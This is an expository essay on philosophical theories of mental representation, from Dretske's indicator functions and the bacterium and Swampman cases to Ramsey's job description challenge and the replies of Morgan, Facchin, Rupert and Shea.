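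As the philosopher Feser (2010) explains on his blog, Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" adds functional meaning to Grice's natural meaning. Suppose a faulty doorbell rings when nobody has pressed the button. The ring doesn't naturally mean that someone has pressed it, but we still count it as meaning that because the bell's function is to signal when someone presses the button. We give the bell this function, but Dretske suggested that there are also natural functions, which most plausibly come from an organism's needs.

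Most theorists who use natural functions explain them historically. An item's function is, roughly, the effect for which selection favoured things of its type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that someone's pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if damage prevents it from secreting any. The gland "should" secrete melatonin only in the sense that this is its function, but that is enough for it to count as failing when it doesn't.

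In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske defined a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else. He distinguished three kinds, which Scaruffi summarises in *The Nature of Consciousness*.

Symbols, such as the marks on a map or in a code, get all their power to represent from people. Blue ink on a map shows where lakes are only because mapmakers are careful, since the ink itself does not depend on water.

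An instrument's states depend on what they represent, and people supply only the function. The position of a fuel gauge's pointer depends on both the fuel level and the current in the gauge's wires. We call it a fuel gauge rather than a current gauge because drivers want to know how much fuel they have.

The states of a natural system of representation depend on the world, as the position of an instrument's pointer does, and their functions come from selection or learning rather than from anyone's purposes. If there are such systems, they could explain how people with purposes came to exist.

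Explaining error as malfunction may not account for enough errors. Fodor pointed out that if a belief is false only when something is abnormal, then beliefs formed in ideal circumstances have to be true. That sounds too optimistic, since someone with perfect eyesight can mistake a horse for a cow in the dark. One could answer that darkness counts as abnormal, but then "abnormal" must not mean "likely to produce false beliefs". Fodor himself thought it might be easier than it first appears to accept that ideal circumstances guarantee true beliefs.

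### The thermostat, step by step

Giving a state a function doesn't yet show that its content makes any difference to what happens. When an opera singer's voice breaks a glass, her words have a meaning, but the glass would break without it. Dretske had already worried about this in 1983. Suppose a friend always knocks three times, pauses, and knocks three times more. The pattern carries the information that your friend has arrived, and it makes you believe that he has. The same knocks frighten a fly, but any loud noise would have frightened it, so the information plays no part. Dretske said that information causes a belief when the properties of a signal that carry the information are the ones that produce the belief. One may still wonder why we should mention the information at all, if the pattern of knocks is enough to produce the belief.

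His answer in 1988 was to distinguish two things that we can ask about a cause. The thermostat shows the difference well. Its strip consists of two metals bonded together. One shrinks more than the other as they cool, so the strip bends, and how far it bends depends on the temperature. So far the strip is an indicator like any other, with no more claim to represent than a tree ring has. Then an engineer connects it to the boiler because its bending indicates the temperature. The strip now has the function of indicating the temperature, and so, on Dretske's definition, it represents the temperature. (The computer scientist John McCarthy went further and credited thermostats with beliefs.)

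At seven one evening the room cools, the strip bends and the boiler starts. Dretske called the cooling the triggering cause, because it explains why the boiler started when it did. The structuring cause is the engineer's wiring, done perhaps years ago, which explains why the strip's bending starts the boiler rather than ringing a bell or doing nothing. The engineer wired it that way because of what the strip indicates, so the strip's information helps to explain why its bending starts the boiler.

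On this account, when an ice cube makes the strip bend in a hot room, the strip misrepresents the room as cold. The strip still indicates its own temperature correctly, but we count the bending as an error because the engineer wanted to heat rooms, not strips. This dependence on an engineer is a problem for a theory of the mind, because she already has beliefs and desires.

### What a rat learns

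Dretske thought that learning could take the engineer's place. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, illustrates this with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which psychologists train animals with rewards. When a light is on, pressing a bar delivers food. The rat has some internal state, C, that indicates that the light is on.

1. Before training, C occurs whenever the light is on, because of how the rat's eyes and brain work. C has no connection with pressing the bar.
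2. The rat presses the bar now and then as it explores. If it does so while C is present, it gets food. If it does so at other times, it gets nothing.
3. The food strengthens the connection between C and pressing, until C is enough to make a hungry rat press the bar.
4. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on. It represents the light as on, and this representation guides what the rat does.

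C now causes the rat to press the bar partly because of what C indicates. Suppose that the light is on a quarter of the time, and that the rat has another state, D, which comes and goes at random. Pressing is rewarded a quarter of the time whether or not D is present, so the rewards don't connect D in particular with pressing. Pressing during C is rewarded every time, because C indicates the light.

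Dretske answered the complaint that content explains nothing by arguing that the rat would not have come to press the bar during C if C had not indicated the light. Stich describes C as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". If sunlight from a window later produces C while the light is off, the rat presses the bar, gets nothing, and has misrepresented the light.

A critic could object that this explains only how the connection came about. Once it exists, C would make the rat press even if C no longer indicated anything. Dretske accepted that the light, or the sunlight, triggers C. But he thought that behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement, so explaining the behaviour means explaining why C causes pressing, and learning does explain that. This will probably not satisfy someone who wants the rat's belief to have some effect now, beyond the effects of C.

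Dretske's strict notion of indication also raises a difficulty. Suppose C occurs 90% of the time when the light is on and 10% of the time when it is off. If the light is on a quarter of the time, pressing during C is rewarded 75% of the time, and pressing without C about 4% of the time. Rewards would presumably still connect C with pressing. Yet C never carried the information that the light was on, in Dretske's sense, because the probability that the light was on given C was 0.75 rather than 1. Learning can't have recruited C for indicating the light if C never indicated it. Dretske could use a weaker notion of indication here, or treat the failures as violations of channel conditions, but a 10% failure rate seems too high to ignore.

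Stich raises a related problem, which is that what an animal's internal state indicates can depend on where the animal lives. Monarch butterflies taste foul, so birds learn to avoid them, and viceroys benefit from looking like monarchs. The bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but monarchs or viceroys where viceroys are common. Stich imagines a region across which viceroys gradually become rarer. There seems to be no principled point at which the birds stop representing "monarch or viceroy" and start representing "monarch", so when a bird in the middle avoids a viceroy, we can't tell whether it has made a mistake.

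Even a perfect indicator indicates too many things. The rat's state indicates that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed a switch, that pressing the bar will produce Rat Chow, and that it will produce food. It even indicates that the laboratory has electricity. Stich accepts that indicating the last of these is not the state's function, but he has no idea how to choose among the others. He finds the same problem outside the laboratory, in a dog that hides in the basement when its drunken owner fumbles with the lock. The dog's state might be about the sound, the fumbling, the owner's mood, or the beating that will follow if it doesn't hide.

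These cases concern what an animal's state represents. One could be unsure about that while being confident that it represents something, so the cases do not revive the worry that a rock represents things. But they weaken the claim that functions make error possible, because whether a state is mistaken depends on what it represents.

### Why the individual has to learn

Natural selection can recruit indicators too. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske discussed moths whose ears respond to the cries of bats and trigger evasive action, and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers turn from red to white over the summer. Red flowers attract the hummingbirds that pollinate the plant early in the season, and white ones attract the hawkmoths that pollinate it after the hummingbirds leave. In both cases, an internal state depends on an external condition and causes a suitable response. But Dretske denied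 that what these states represent explains what the individual moth or plant does.

His reason again concerned structuring causes. A moth's internal state makes it dive because its genes built it that way. Among its ancestors, the state indicated bats, and moths with this wiring survived, which explains why such moths are common today. But suppose the bats disappeared before this moth hatched, and only a harmless machine now makes the bats' sound. The moth would still have the same wiring and dive. Unlike the rat's wiring, its wiring does not depend on what the state has indicated during the moth's own life.

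Suppose a basketball club admits only tall people. This rule explains why all the club's members are tall, but not why a member named Sam is tall. Similarly, selection may explain why a population consists of moths that dive without explaining why a particular moth dives. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether the comparison is fair. Selection affects which moths have offspring, and a moth would not have had its genes if its ancestors had died young, so perhaps selection does help explain why that moth dives.

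The learning requirement excludes plants, the fixed responses of insects, and presumably many of a newborn baby's reflexes. It also excludes thermostats, because an engineer, rather than learning, recruited their internal states to control the heating. But the requirement applies only to content that explains behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske had earlier made learning a condition of having any determinate content, but by 1988 he seems to have dropped this. The moth's state may therefore represent a bat, even though the moth does not dive *because* of what the state represents. So learning helps Dretske separate beliefs from simpler states, but it no longer limits which things represent.

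### Bacteria and magnets

Dretske's own test case shows that even a bacterium can count as a representer on his account. Some marine bacteria cannot tolerate oxygen and contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards the north, so a bacterium that follows its magnets swims down into sediment with little oxygen. If we hold a bar magnet above it, the bacterium swims up and dies. This looks like an example of what Dretske was looking for in 1986, "nature's way of making a mistake".

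But he saw that we could describe the case differently. Perhaps the magnetosomes have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, in which case the bar magnet made them misrepresent. Or perhaps their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. Selection doesn't seem to decide between these descriptions, because in the past magnetosomes helped bacteria to avoid oxygen *by* responding to the magnetic field. The bar magnet is like the ice cube on the thermostat's strip, except that there is no engineer we could ask what the magnetosomes were meant to indicate.

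Philosophers call this the problem of distal content. The magnetic field is the proximal (near) condition, and the lack of oxygen is the distal (distant) one. The problem also arises for human perception. When you see a chair across the room, you represent the chair and not the light coming from it, which is why you might try to sit on the chair.

Even if the bacterium also had a light sensor, so that either magnetism or darkness could send it downwards, its state could have the function of indicating "magnetic north or reduced light" rather than low oxygen. Dretske concluded that a creature's state has determinate content about a distant condition only if the creature can learn new ways of detecting that condition. If a creature could learn to associate almost any sign with low oxygen, there would be no fixed list of signs for its state to indicate, while the distant condition would stay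 the same.

Whether this works is controversial. At any moment, the creature has learned only a limited number of signs, which a critic can list. Dretske would reply that the list will change over time without the state's function changing. The proposal also seems to imply that innate perceptual systems can't misrepresent anything, which is very hard to believe.

Ruth Millikan dealt with the bacteria by asking what a signal does for the system that uses it. DeLancey explains in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that the magnetosomes move the bacterium away from oxygen-rich water, and that selection favoured them for this. Their content is therefore something like "this way is away from the oxygen", since the direction of the magnetic field is no use to a bacterium in itself. On this account, the bar magnet does cause an error. Millikan makes the content more definite, but this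 strengthens the case that bacteria represent.

### Adrenaline

If bacteria represent, then parts of our bodies that we don't usually think of as representing may do so too. Millikan (2008), in *Some Different Ways to Think*, describes adrenaline in the bloodstream as a signal of "some circumstance or other requiring a sudden burst of strenuous activity". The only significant variable in such a signal is when it occurs. Ideally, it occurs when the body needs to exert itself, and it prepares the body to do so. The adrenaline released during a panic attack, when there is nothing to run from, would presumably count as a false signal.

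Millikan thinks that the simplest signals both report a condition and direct a response to it. She calls them "pushmi-pullyu" signals, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and includes the various chemical messengers in the blood. In this paper she says that such primitive structures "hardly deserve the title 'representations'" and calls them intentional signals instead, though she notes that elsewhere she has called things with this double structure representations. Under either label, on her view, they can match or fail to match the world, as beliefs can, because of their functions.

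This result is far from pan-representationalism, because rocks, puddles and tree rings have no biological functions and so don't represent anything. But insulin rises when blood sugar is high, and it makes the liver store sugar. By the same reasoning, insulin signals that blood sugar is high, and the liver is one of the organs that respond to this signal. A psychologist who wanted to distinguish the brain from the liver by saying that only the brain represents or uses representations would need to add a further condition.

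Dretske might try to resist by distinguishing the function of indicating from other functions. Adrenaline, he could say, has the function of preparing the body for exertion, not of indicating that exertion is necessary. The heart beats faster when someone runs, but its function is to pump blood, not to indicate running. This distinction is plausible, but it also threatens cases that Dretske wanted to keep. Selection favours a trait for its effects, and carrying information is a relation to something else, not an effect. Magnetosomes steer the bacterium, and an eye helps an animal find food and avoid predators. If steering is not indicating, it isn't clear why either has the function of indicating rather than the function of doing something that requires an indicator.

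Dretske could say that C came to cause the rat's pressing because of what C indicated, so learning recruited C to indicate. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function does not produce representation, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory. Perhaps we should instead stop looking for a single notion of representation. Lockery and Stich (1989) complain that philosophers treat animals only as simple models of human thought, and suggest that quite different notions of representation may each help to explain intelligent behaviour. A notion that suits bacteria could then be legitimate even if it has little to do with belief.

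### Swampman

Requiring functions may also exclude too much. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to remember them. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so neither selection nor learning has given his internal states a function. If representation requires functions with a history, nothing in him represents a cow when he looks at one. Most people find this hard to accept, because his brain is exactly like that of someone who does see a cow.

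Swampman's states carry plenty of information, so a theory based on information alone implies that he represents things, but it implies the same about the rock. Dretske added a requirement about history partly to allow for error, and that requirement also rules out Swampman as a representer.

One reply is to accept the conclusion, as Dretske did. In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), he tried to make it less strange by imagining a chance duplicate of his car. The pointer where the fuel gauge should be does not move, but it is hard to call it broken, since nobody made it to do anything. If the duplicate car has no fuel gauge, perhaps Swampman has no beliefs. The comparison works well for error, but people may feel surer that Swampman sees the cow than that any account of functions is correct.

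Those who accept that Swampman has no beliefs can add that they are not analysing our everyday concept of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that most of these theories aim to describe what mental states really are, as chemistry describes water, and that being good at recognising water doesn't make someone an expert on its nature. We have never met a creature with no history, so our instincts about one may not count for much. Still, if Swampman existed and lived an ordinary life, psychologists would probably explain his behaviour as they explain anyone else's.

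One could instead drop the appeal to history and identify a state's function with its contribution to the activities of the system that contains it. Swampman's heart then has the function of pumping blood as soon as he exists. Critics object that this makes malfunction hard to explain. If a part's function is what it contributes, a part that contributes nothing has no function and so cannot malfunction, and functions no longer explain how error is possible. Defenders reply that a malfunctioning part is one that behaves unlike most parts of its kind. But there is only one Swampman, so it is not obvious what kind he belongs to.

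Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, looks for a compromise. He accepts that content must rest on structures that persist for the kind of reason that gives things functions, but argues that Swampman's states can come to meet this requirement. On Dretske's theory, this might happen if Swampman reached for a nettle, got stung, and afterwards kept away from nettles. Some state of his would then control his movements because of what it indicates, just as the rat's does. He would have his first belief about nettles, but his apparent memories of Davidson's friends would have no function until some later use gave them one.

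## Further conditions on content and on use

Suppose an archaeologist finds a clay tablet covered in scratches. She might be sure that it is writing but have no idea what it means. Or she might have a rule for turning patterns of scratches into numbers. The rule would give her a number for the tablet, but also for a boulder scratched by a glacier. She could use it to work out what the scratches mean if they mean anything, but not whether they do.

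Theories of representation face the same two questions: what a state represents, and whether it represents at all. Conditions that answer only the first do not address the worry that rocks represent, because a rock may satisfy them just as a boulder satisfies the archaeologist's rule.

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, complains that philosophers often treat the two questions as one. He thinks Millikan did so when she used her theory of content as a theory of representation too, with the result that adrenaline counts as representing emergencies. Other critics have objected that her theory implies that saliva represents food.

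### Two rules for fixing content

Fodor's theory is mainly an answer to the question about content. Its central relation, which he called asymmetric dependence, is that horses prompt "cow" only because cows do, and not the other way round. The fuller version also requires that cows cause "cow" as a matter of law, and that other things sometimes cause it too.

The warmth of a rock doesn't mean sun on this theory, because fires would warm the rock even if sunlight didn't. But fires, hot winds and the sun each warm the rock only because heat warms it, and heat would still warm it if any one of them gave off none. So perhaps the warmth means that heat has reached the rock. Fodor could answer that fires and winds warm the rock by means of heat, whereas a horse seen on a dark night doesn't cause the thought of a cow by means of a cow.

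That difference is real, but it doesn't apply to a door lock. A burglar's pick opens the lock only because the lock is built to respond to a key, and the key would still open it if a better design kept picks out. The pick doesn't work through the key, just as the horse doesn't work through the cow. If asymmetric dependence were enough for meaning, the lock's opening would mean that someone had used the key, and it would be false when a burglar picked the lock.

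The lock example faces an objection that also applies to Fodor's cow example. A pick might still work if we changed only the slot so that the key no longer fitted, but horses on dark nights might also still prompt "cow" if all cows turned purple. Fodor therefore needs a way to exclude such cases, and the same exclusion would presumably apply to the lock. This supports Seager's charge that the theory does not prevent everything from being meaningful. Fodor could apply his conditions only to symbols in a mind, but then that restriction would exclude locks, and asymmetric dependence would only determine what the symbols mean.

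The philosopher Chris Eliasmith proposed a statistical rule. Roughly, a state represents whichever of the events causally related to it has the highest statistical dependence with it, taking all the circumstances in which the state might occur together. Suppose that a girl sees a hundred animals, of which 20 are cows and 20 are horses. Her "cow" state occurs for 19 of the cows, for two horses that she sees in poor light, and for nothing else. We can compare some candidates for its content by their mutual information with the state:

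| Candidate content | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| Cow | 0.55 bits |
| Cow or horse | 0.34 bits |
| Cow, or horse in poor light | 0.68 bits |

The rule ranks "cow" above "cow or horse", because the state usually doesn't occur in response to horses. This allows for error, since the state can represent cows and still occur when there is only a horse. But the rule ranks "cow, or horse in poor light" above "cow", and it might rank the pattern of light on the girl's retina above both. So the rule needs a further limit on which events are candidates for what the state represents.

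A rock satisfies this rule more easily than it satisfies Fodor's. The rock that was warm on 55 evenings in a hundred shared about 0.40 bits with the sun. If it is warm exactly when enough heat has reached its surface, it shares about 0.99 bits with the arrival of that heat, which is all the uncertainty about whether the rock would be warm. A state that depends on anything will nearly always depend on one event more than on any other (there could be a tie), so the rule gives a content to almost any such state. Eliasmith was trying to explain what neurons represent, so he didn't need a rule that excluded rocks. Anyone who wants to exclude them needs a different sort of condition, and most philosophers have looked for it in how a system uses its states.

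### Ramsey's job description

Morgan imagines a kidney specialist who announces that kidneys use representations to filter blood. When asked how, she describes the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that regulate them. This might be an excellent explanation of how kidneys work, but we would want to know why she had mentioned representations. William Ramsey thought we should ask psychologists and neuroscientists the same question. His job description challenge is to show that a state they call a representation functions as one, so that calling it a representation helps explain what happens.

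Ramsey took the job description partly from common sense, on which a representation is about something, can misrepresent it, and has its effects partly because of what it is about. For example, I greet someone if I take him for a friend, but not if I take him for an enemy. The content of maps and words makes a difference because people read them. Positing an inner reader for the states in our heads would lead to a regress, so a theory has to show how a mechanism could use a state as a representation without anyone interpreting it.

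One can try to meet the challenge by analogy. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, explains that if a brain state works much like a map, we have a reason to count it as a representation, since maps clearly are representations. If it works much like a battery, we don't. Saying that a battery represents how much longer the torch will shine would add nothing to our understanding of the torch, and it might mislead researchers into asking how the battery encodes this content when they should be asking how it stores energy.

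Ramsey argued that many of the states scientists call representations are more like the battery. A neuroscientist finds a cell in the visual cortex that fires when an edge at a certain angle is in view, and calls it an edge detector. Researchers who build artificial neural networks find a unit that becomes active for certain inputs, and say that it represents those inputs. In each case, they call the state a representation because something reliably causes it. Ramsey called such states receptors and argued that they are only causal relays, which pass an effect along.

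His example is an automatic tap, whose infrared sensor detects your hands and turns on the water. The sensor plays the same role as the handle on an ordinary tap, and nobody thinks that a handle represents hands. We could understand everything the tap does without saying that it "recognises" that someone wants to wash, though we might talk that way.

Dretske's answer was to require that a system recruit the state *because* of what it indicates. Ramsey thought this was still too weak. Suppose you plant a tree where it will shade your bench on hot afternoons. You are exploiting the way the shadow's position depends on the sun's, but you want shade, not information about the sun. If you used the tree as a sundial instead, its shadow would work as a representation. A reliable dependence can therefore be the reason for putting something in place even if that thing's job is not to inform anyone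 or anything.

A gun's firing pin is a similar case. Its position depends on whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths include the pin because of this dependence, but it would be odd to say that the pin represents the trigger. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, adds the example of a spark plug, which links the accelerator pedal to the drive shaft. He thinks such cases show that a state can meet Dretske's conditions without being a representation.

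Ramsey did accept what he called structural representations. The parts of a structural representation stand in the same relations as the parts of its target, and a system uses the representation as a stand-in for that target. One of his examples is a toy car that has to follow an S-shaped road. The car contains an S-shaped groove, and as the car moves forward, a rudder runs along the groove and turns the wheels. The car gets round the bends because the groove has the shape of the road, and this works without anyone looking at the groove.

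Ramsey's account excludes rocks, thermostats, taps and firing pins. It also excludes the cells in a frog's eye that respond to flies, at least if they are only receptors, but it admits a toy car. Ramsey thought that older theories, which described the mind as manipulating symbols, often relied on structural representations, while the neural network theories replacing them mostly relied on receptors. That would mean much of cognitive science was giving up on representation while still using the word.

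### What receptors might still do

Ramsey's argument has a gap. The tree shows that being a recruited receptor is not enough to make something a representation. It doesn't follow that no receptor is a representation, since some might qualify because of something else they do.

Morgan makes this point with fruit flies, which have nerve cells that respond to temperature. These cells help the fly avoid extreme heat, as the tree helps you stay cool, but they might also inform the fly about where the heat is coming from. Likewise, if you read a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, you are using the forecast to stay dry, but it still informs you about the rain.

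Sprevak suggests that receptors might also contribute to a model of the world. Other parts of the brain combine an edge detector's activity with that of many similar cells to build a model of what is in front of a person, and she acts successfully because edges in the model correspond to edges in the world. The cell's dependence on edges could then determine what it represents, while its place in the model makes it a representation. On this view, Ramsey was right that being a receptor is not enough to make something a representation, but wrong to conclude that neuroscience could do without representations.

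A 1988 result that Morgan describes supports the idea that we have to look at how the rest of the system uses a cell. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained an artificial neural network to work out the shapes of objects from their shading. Some of its units came to respond to edges and lines much as cells in the visual cortex do, so anyone who had recorded only what they responded to would have called them edge detectors. Lehky and Sejnowski also analysed what the units contributed to the network, and this suggested that they were extracting information about how surfaces curve.

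Sprevak's suggestion excludes thermostats and taps if we require a model with many parts. It seems to admit any animal whose senses feed into a model that guides its behaviour, which might include insects. But it doesn't set a minimum for how rich the model must be, and Morgan argues that no minimum could separate representations from everything else.

### Are receptors structural representations?

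Morgan starts from the psychologist Randy Gallistel's account of structural representation, which he considers the most precise one available. On this account, an internal system represents an external one if three conditions hold:

1. Relations among the states of the internal system match relations among the states of the external one.
2. Causal connections between the two systems produce and maintain this match.
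3. The internal system guides the organism's behaviour towards the external one.

A match of relations is not enough by itself for representation, because such matches are very common. A map of the New York subway might match the connections among some neurons in your brain, but it doesn't represent them. Sprevak makes a similar point using the letters on his car's number plate and in his dog's name. The conditions about causes and behaviour are supposed to exclude such cases.

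But receptors appear to meet all three conditions. The hotter the room, the further a thermostat's strip bends, so the order of the strip's positions matches the order of temperatures. Heat maintains the match, and the strip controls the heating. Even a receptor with only two states can match something with two relevant states. Morgan compares the oil light on a dashboard with a fuel gauge. The light distinguishes fewer states than the gauge, but it measures something just as much as the gauge does. Conversely, anything that meets Gallistel's conditions depends on its target and guides behaviour because of that dependence, which is roughly what Dretske required of a receptor. Morgan concludes that receptors and structural representations are the same thing, so either both meet the job description challenge or neither does.

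His best example is the circadian clock, a set of chemical reactions that repeats about every 24 hours. Daylight keeps the cycle in step with the sun, and the clock lets an organism suit its activities to the time of day. Gallistel described it as perhaps the simplest well-documented case of the kind of match he had in mind. According to Morgan, Dretske also counted it as a representation. The Somalian cavefish evolved for millions of years without sunlight. Its clock has a period of 47 hours and doesn't follow the sun, so on both accounts it represents nothing.

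Plants have circadian clocks too, so both accounts imply that plants represent the time of day. Ramsey told Morgan that he might accept this, since he never claimed that only minds contain structural representations.

A representation is decoupled if it can work when its target is absent, as when someone in Rome counts the windows of her flat in New York. Requiring decoupling may not exclude plants, because some seem to meet the requirement. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face the place where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days in darkness. *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that biologists often study, prepares chemical defences at the right time of day against insects that eat it, even without light. Morgan grants that the plants' internal clocks represent, but denies that they are mental representations like those involved in memory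 or imagination. So he thinks we still need an account of what makes a representation mental.

### Using the relations between states

A defender of Ramsey could reply that the thermostat doesn't *use* the match between the strip's positions and the temperatures. When someone plans a route with a map, it matters to her that the station is closer to the church than to the museum. But the thermostat never compares one position of its strip with another. Suppose we rebuilt the thermostat so that the strip was longest at a medium temperature, and rewired it so that each length still produced the right response. The order of lengths would no longer match the order of temperatures, but the thermostat would work just as well.

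Facchin discusses this reply, which comes from the philosophers Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, along with Nicholas Shea's example of vervet monkeys. Vervets have different alarm calls for different predators. Suppose the calls for taller predators were higher in pitch. The calls would then match the predators' heights, but the monkeys respond to each call separately and ignore how its pitch compares with that of the others. Shea concludes that they do not exploit the match.

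Facchin responds that every receptor has to exploit a match in timing. If the room is cold and then warm an hour later, the strip must be in its cold position and then in its warm position an hour later, or the heating will go wrong. Similarly, the vervets must give their calls in the order the predators appear.

This doesn't seem to be enough. The thermostat works if the strip is in the right position at each moment, and the correct order follows automatically. Nothing in the thermostat responds to the order itself. But in the dark, a plant's clock gets from its evening state to its morning state only by passing through the states in between, in the right order and at about the right speed, so the relations between its states do seem to matter. Requiring that a system use these relations would therefore probably exclude thermostats, taps and fly detectors, but it would still admit plants.

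Facchin's larger aim is to show that structural representations fail Ramsey's challenge as well. He takes what he considers the most demanding account of them, Gładziejewski's, on which an internal state or structure must

1. have a structure similar to that of its target,
2. guide the system's actions through this similarity,
3. be capable of working when it is decoupled from the target, and
4. be capable of errors that the system can detect.

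Maps meet all four conditions. You can use one to plan a walk round a city you have never visited, and if you keep getting lost, you can tell the map is wrong.

Facchin argues that some receptors in simple robots meet them too. DidaBots, robots built to gather cubes into clusters, have sensors on their sides but not at the front. They keep pushing a cube while the sensors detect nothing, so Facchin says decoupled receptors govern the pushing. Another robot had to follow a moving target. When the target was out of view, a unit that fed its own noisy output back into itself made the robot look around. A third robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze. It compared its sensory input with the input that the rest of its network predicted, and the difference drove its motors, which Facchin counts as detecting an error.

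The robot in the maze is a more convincing example than the DidaBot, because it has to act on something it can't currently sense, and its expectations can turn out to be wrong. A DidaBot's sensors are decoupled only in the sense that they sometimes have nothing to detect, which is also true of a smoke alarm. They don't stand in for an absent cube the way a map stands in for an absent city.

Facchin uses a smoke alarm to resist the conclusion that such robots simply show that some receptors are representations. In an ordinary optical alarm, smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensitive surface, which closes a switch and sets off the bell. Suppose that fires in a certain building also produce heavy, poisonous fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the alarm on the ceiling. An engineer wants the bell to ring until the fumes have cleared, so she adds a capacitor,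 which stores charge while the fire burns and then keeps the bell ringing as it slowly discharges. A longer fire produces both more charge and more fumes, so the charge carries information about the fumes although the alarm never comes into contact with them. To correct false alarms, she also adds a timer and a heat-sensitive strip, which switch off the bell if the temperature doesn't rise within a certain time.

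According to Facchin, the capacitor meets all four conditions. Its charge rises and falls with the fumes, which keeps the bell ringing for the right length of time. The capacitor works without contact with the fumes, and the alarm can correct its mistakes. Yet he thinks the capacitor is plainly just a battery for the bell. If so, meeting Gładziejewski's conditions isn't enough to make something a representation, and structural representations face the same problem as receptors.

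How much this shows depends on how sure we are that the capacitor doesn't represent anything. It powers the bell, but the engineer chose its size because its charge runs down at about the rate at which the fumes clear. That sounds rather like treating the charge as an estimate of the fumes. However, one could say the same of an egg timer, and the engineer did the estimating, not the capacitor. People who already think that thermostats represent will probably think that the capacitor does too, and people who don't will probably agree with Facchin.

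### Asking what kind of system the state belongs to

Rupert can avoid arguing about capacitors, because he wants to explain only *mental* representation. In his view, a state that detects or indicates something becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions:

1. It belongs to a cognitive architecture, a system whose parts work together to produce intelligent behaviour such as holding a conversation or designing a building.
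2. It helps to guide this behaviour partly through capacities like those of a representation. For example, it helps to direct behaviour towards the thing that it tracks.
3. Its role in the system depends on distinctively cognitive kinds of processing.

His examples of cognitive processing include backpropagation of error, a method of training artificial neural networks that calculates how much each connection contributed to a mistake and adjusts it accordingly. Another is the way some models of thought merge a chain of rules that solved an earlier problem into a single reusable rule.

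Suppose that some unit in your head tends to become active when your friend John is around, and helps to produce behaviour directed at him, such as saying hello or lending him a book. One day you say "Hi, John" to a stranger called Tom. The better explanation is that the unit represents John and you made a mistake, although saying that it represents John or Tom would also fit everything you have done so far. Rupert compares this second explanation to overfitting in statistics, where a model fits the existing data very closely but predicts new data badly.

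Rupert also replies to the complaint that receptors are just causal relays, arguing that relations such as indication can be common and still contribute to something special when they occur in the right kind of system. He compares them to the forces between electric charges, which operate nearly everywhere, including when a cell copies information from its DNA. Nobody concludes from this that DNA plays no distinctive role in biology. An edge detector helps someone to see a table, which she might then put a cup on or push against the door to keep out an intruder, while a thermostat's strip contributes to nothing like this.

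The analogy with DNA shows that representations could be made from common ingredients. It doesn't show that Rupert has found what must be added to them. Ramsey could still ask why belonging to an intelligent system turns a relay into a representation when it doesn't turn a heart into one. Rupert's condition that the state guide behaviour towards what it tracks is meant to answer this, so his account seems to depend more on that condition than on the other two.

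Rupert thinks that if Ramsey's case of the shade tree involves a representation, it is in the gardener's head. The tree itself has learned nothing and guides no behaviour. Perhaps some state of the gardener's responds to cool places, and moving into the shade has strengthened the connection between this state and moving towards shady spots. That state may later help to explain why she plants a tree.

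Rupert's conditions exclude rocks, thermostats, firing pins and the immune system, and presumably bacteria and plants. But he expects scientists to discover what counts as intelligent behaviour as they go along, so plants might qualify if the best models of human thought turned out to fit them too. A small neural network that had learned to control a boiler through backpropagation would be an awkward case, because its processing would be of a cognitive kind but it would show little intelligent behaviour.

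*Representation Re-construed* also appeals to the kind of system, but to explain when scientists *describe* something as a representation. It argues that they apply the word to receptors only in things they see as organisms, meaning things with goals, behaviour that promotes those goals, and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. This explains why neuroscientists readily describe receptors in frogs as representations, but not firing pins in guns. It also explains why people hesitate to say that Herbert, a 1980s robot that collected drinks cans in a laboratory at MIT, represents cans. They are more willing to say so the more readily they see Herbert as wanting cans.

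This may well be right about how scientists talk. But people can see goals in all sorts of things, and the paper gives the example of someone who says that his satnav is trying to kill him. The account therefore explains when we attribute representations but leaves open whether we are right to do so. It doesn't answer the worry that we are also wrong to attribute them to frogs.

### Asking whether information explains success

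Shea's theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) doesn't require a mind or an organism's goals. A system has what Shea calls a task function if it reliably produces some result across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if a process such as natural selection, learning or design has stabilised that behaviour. He also allows the behaviour to be stabilised by helping an individual survive, so a creature like Swampman could acquire functions after living for a while.

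Shea then asks how the system manages this. Sometimes it does so because its internal states bear a useful relation to the world. They might correlate with conditions outside the system, or relations among them might match relations among things outside. If the system exploits such a relation to perform its function, the relation helps to determine what the states represent. The content then explains why the system succeeds when its states are correct and fails when they aren't.

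Suppose a rat finds its way home across a field from many starting points. Learning has stabilised this behaviour because getting home led to food and safety. If we find brain cells whose activity correlates with the rat's location, and the rat uses these cells to choose which way to turn, we can explain how it gets home from so many places. When the cells' activity corresponds to the wrong place, the rat will tend to go the wrong way.

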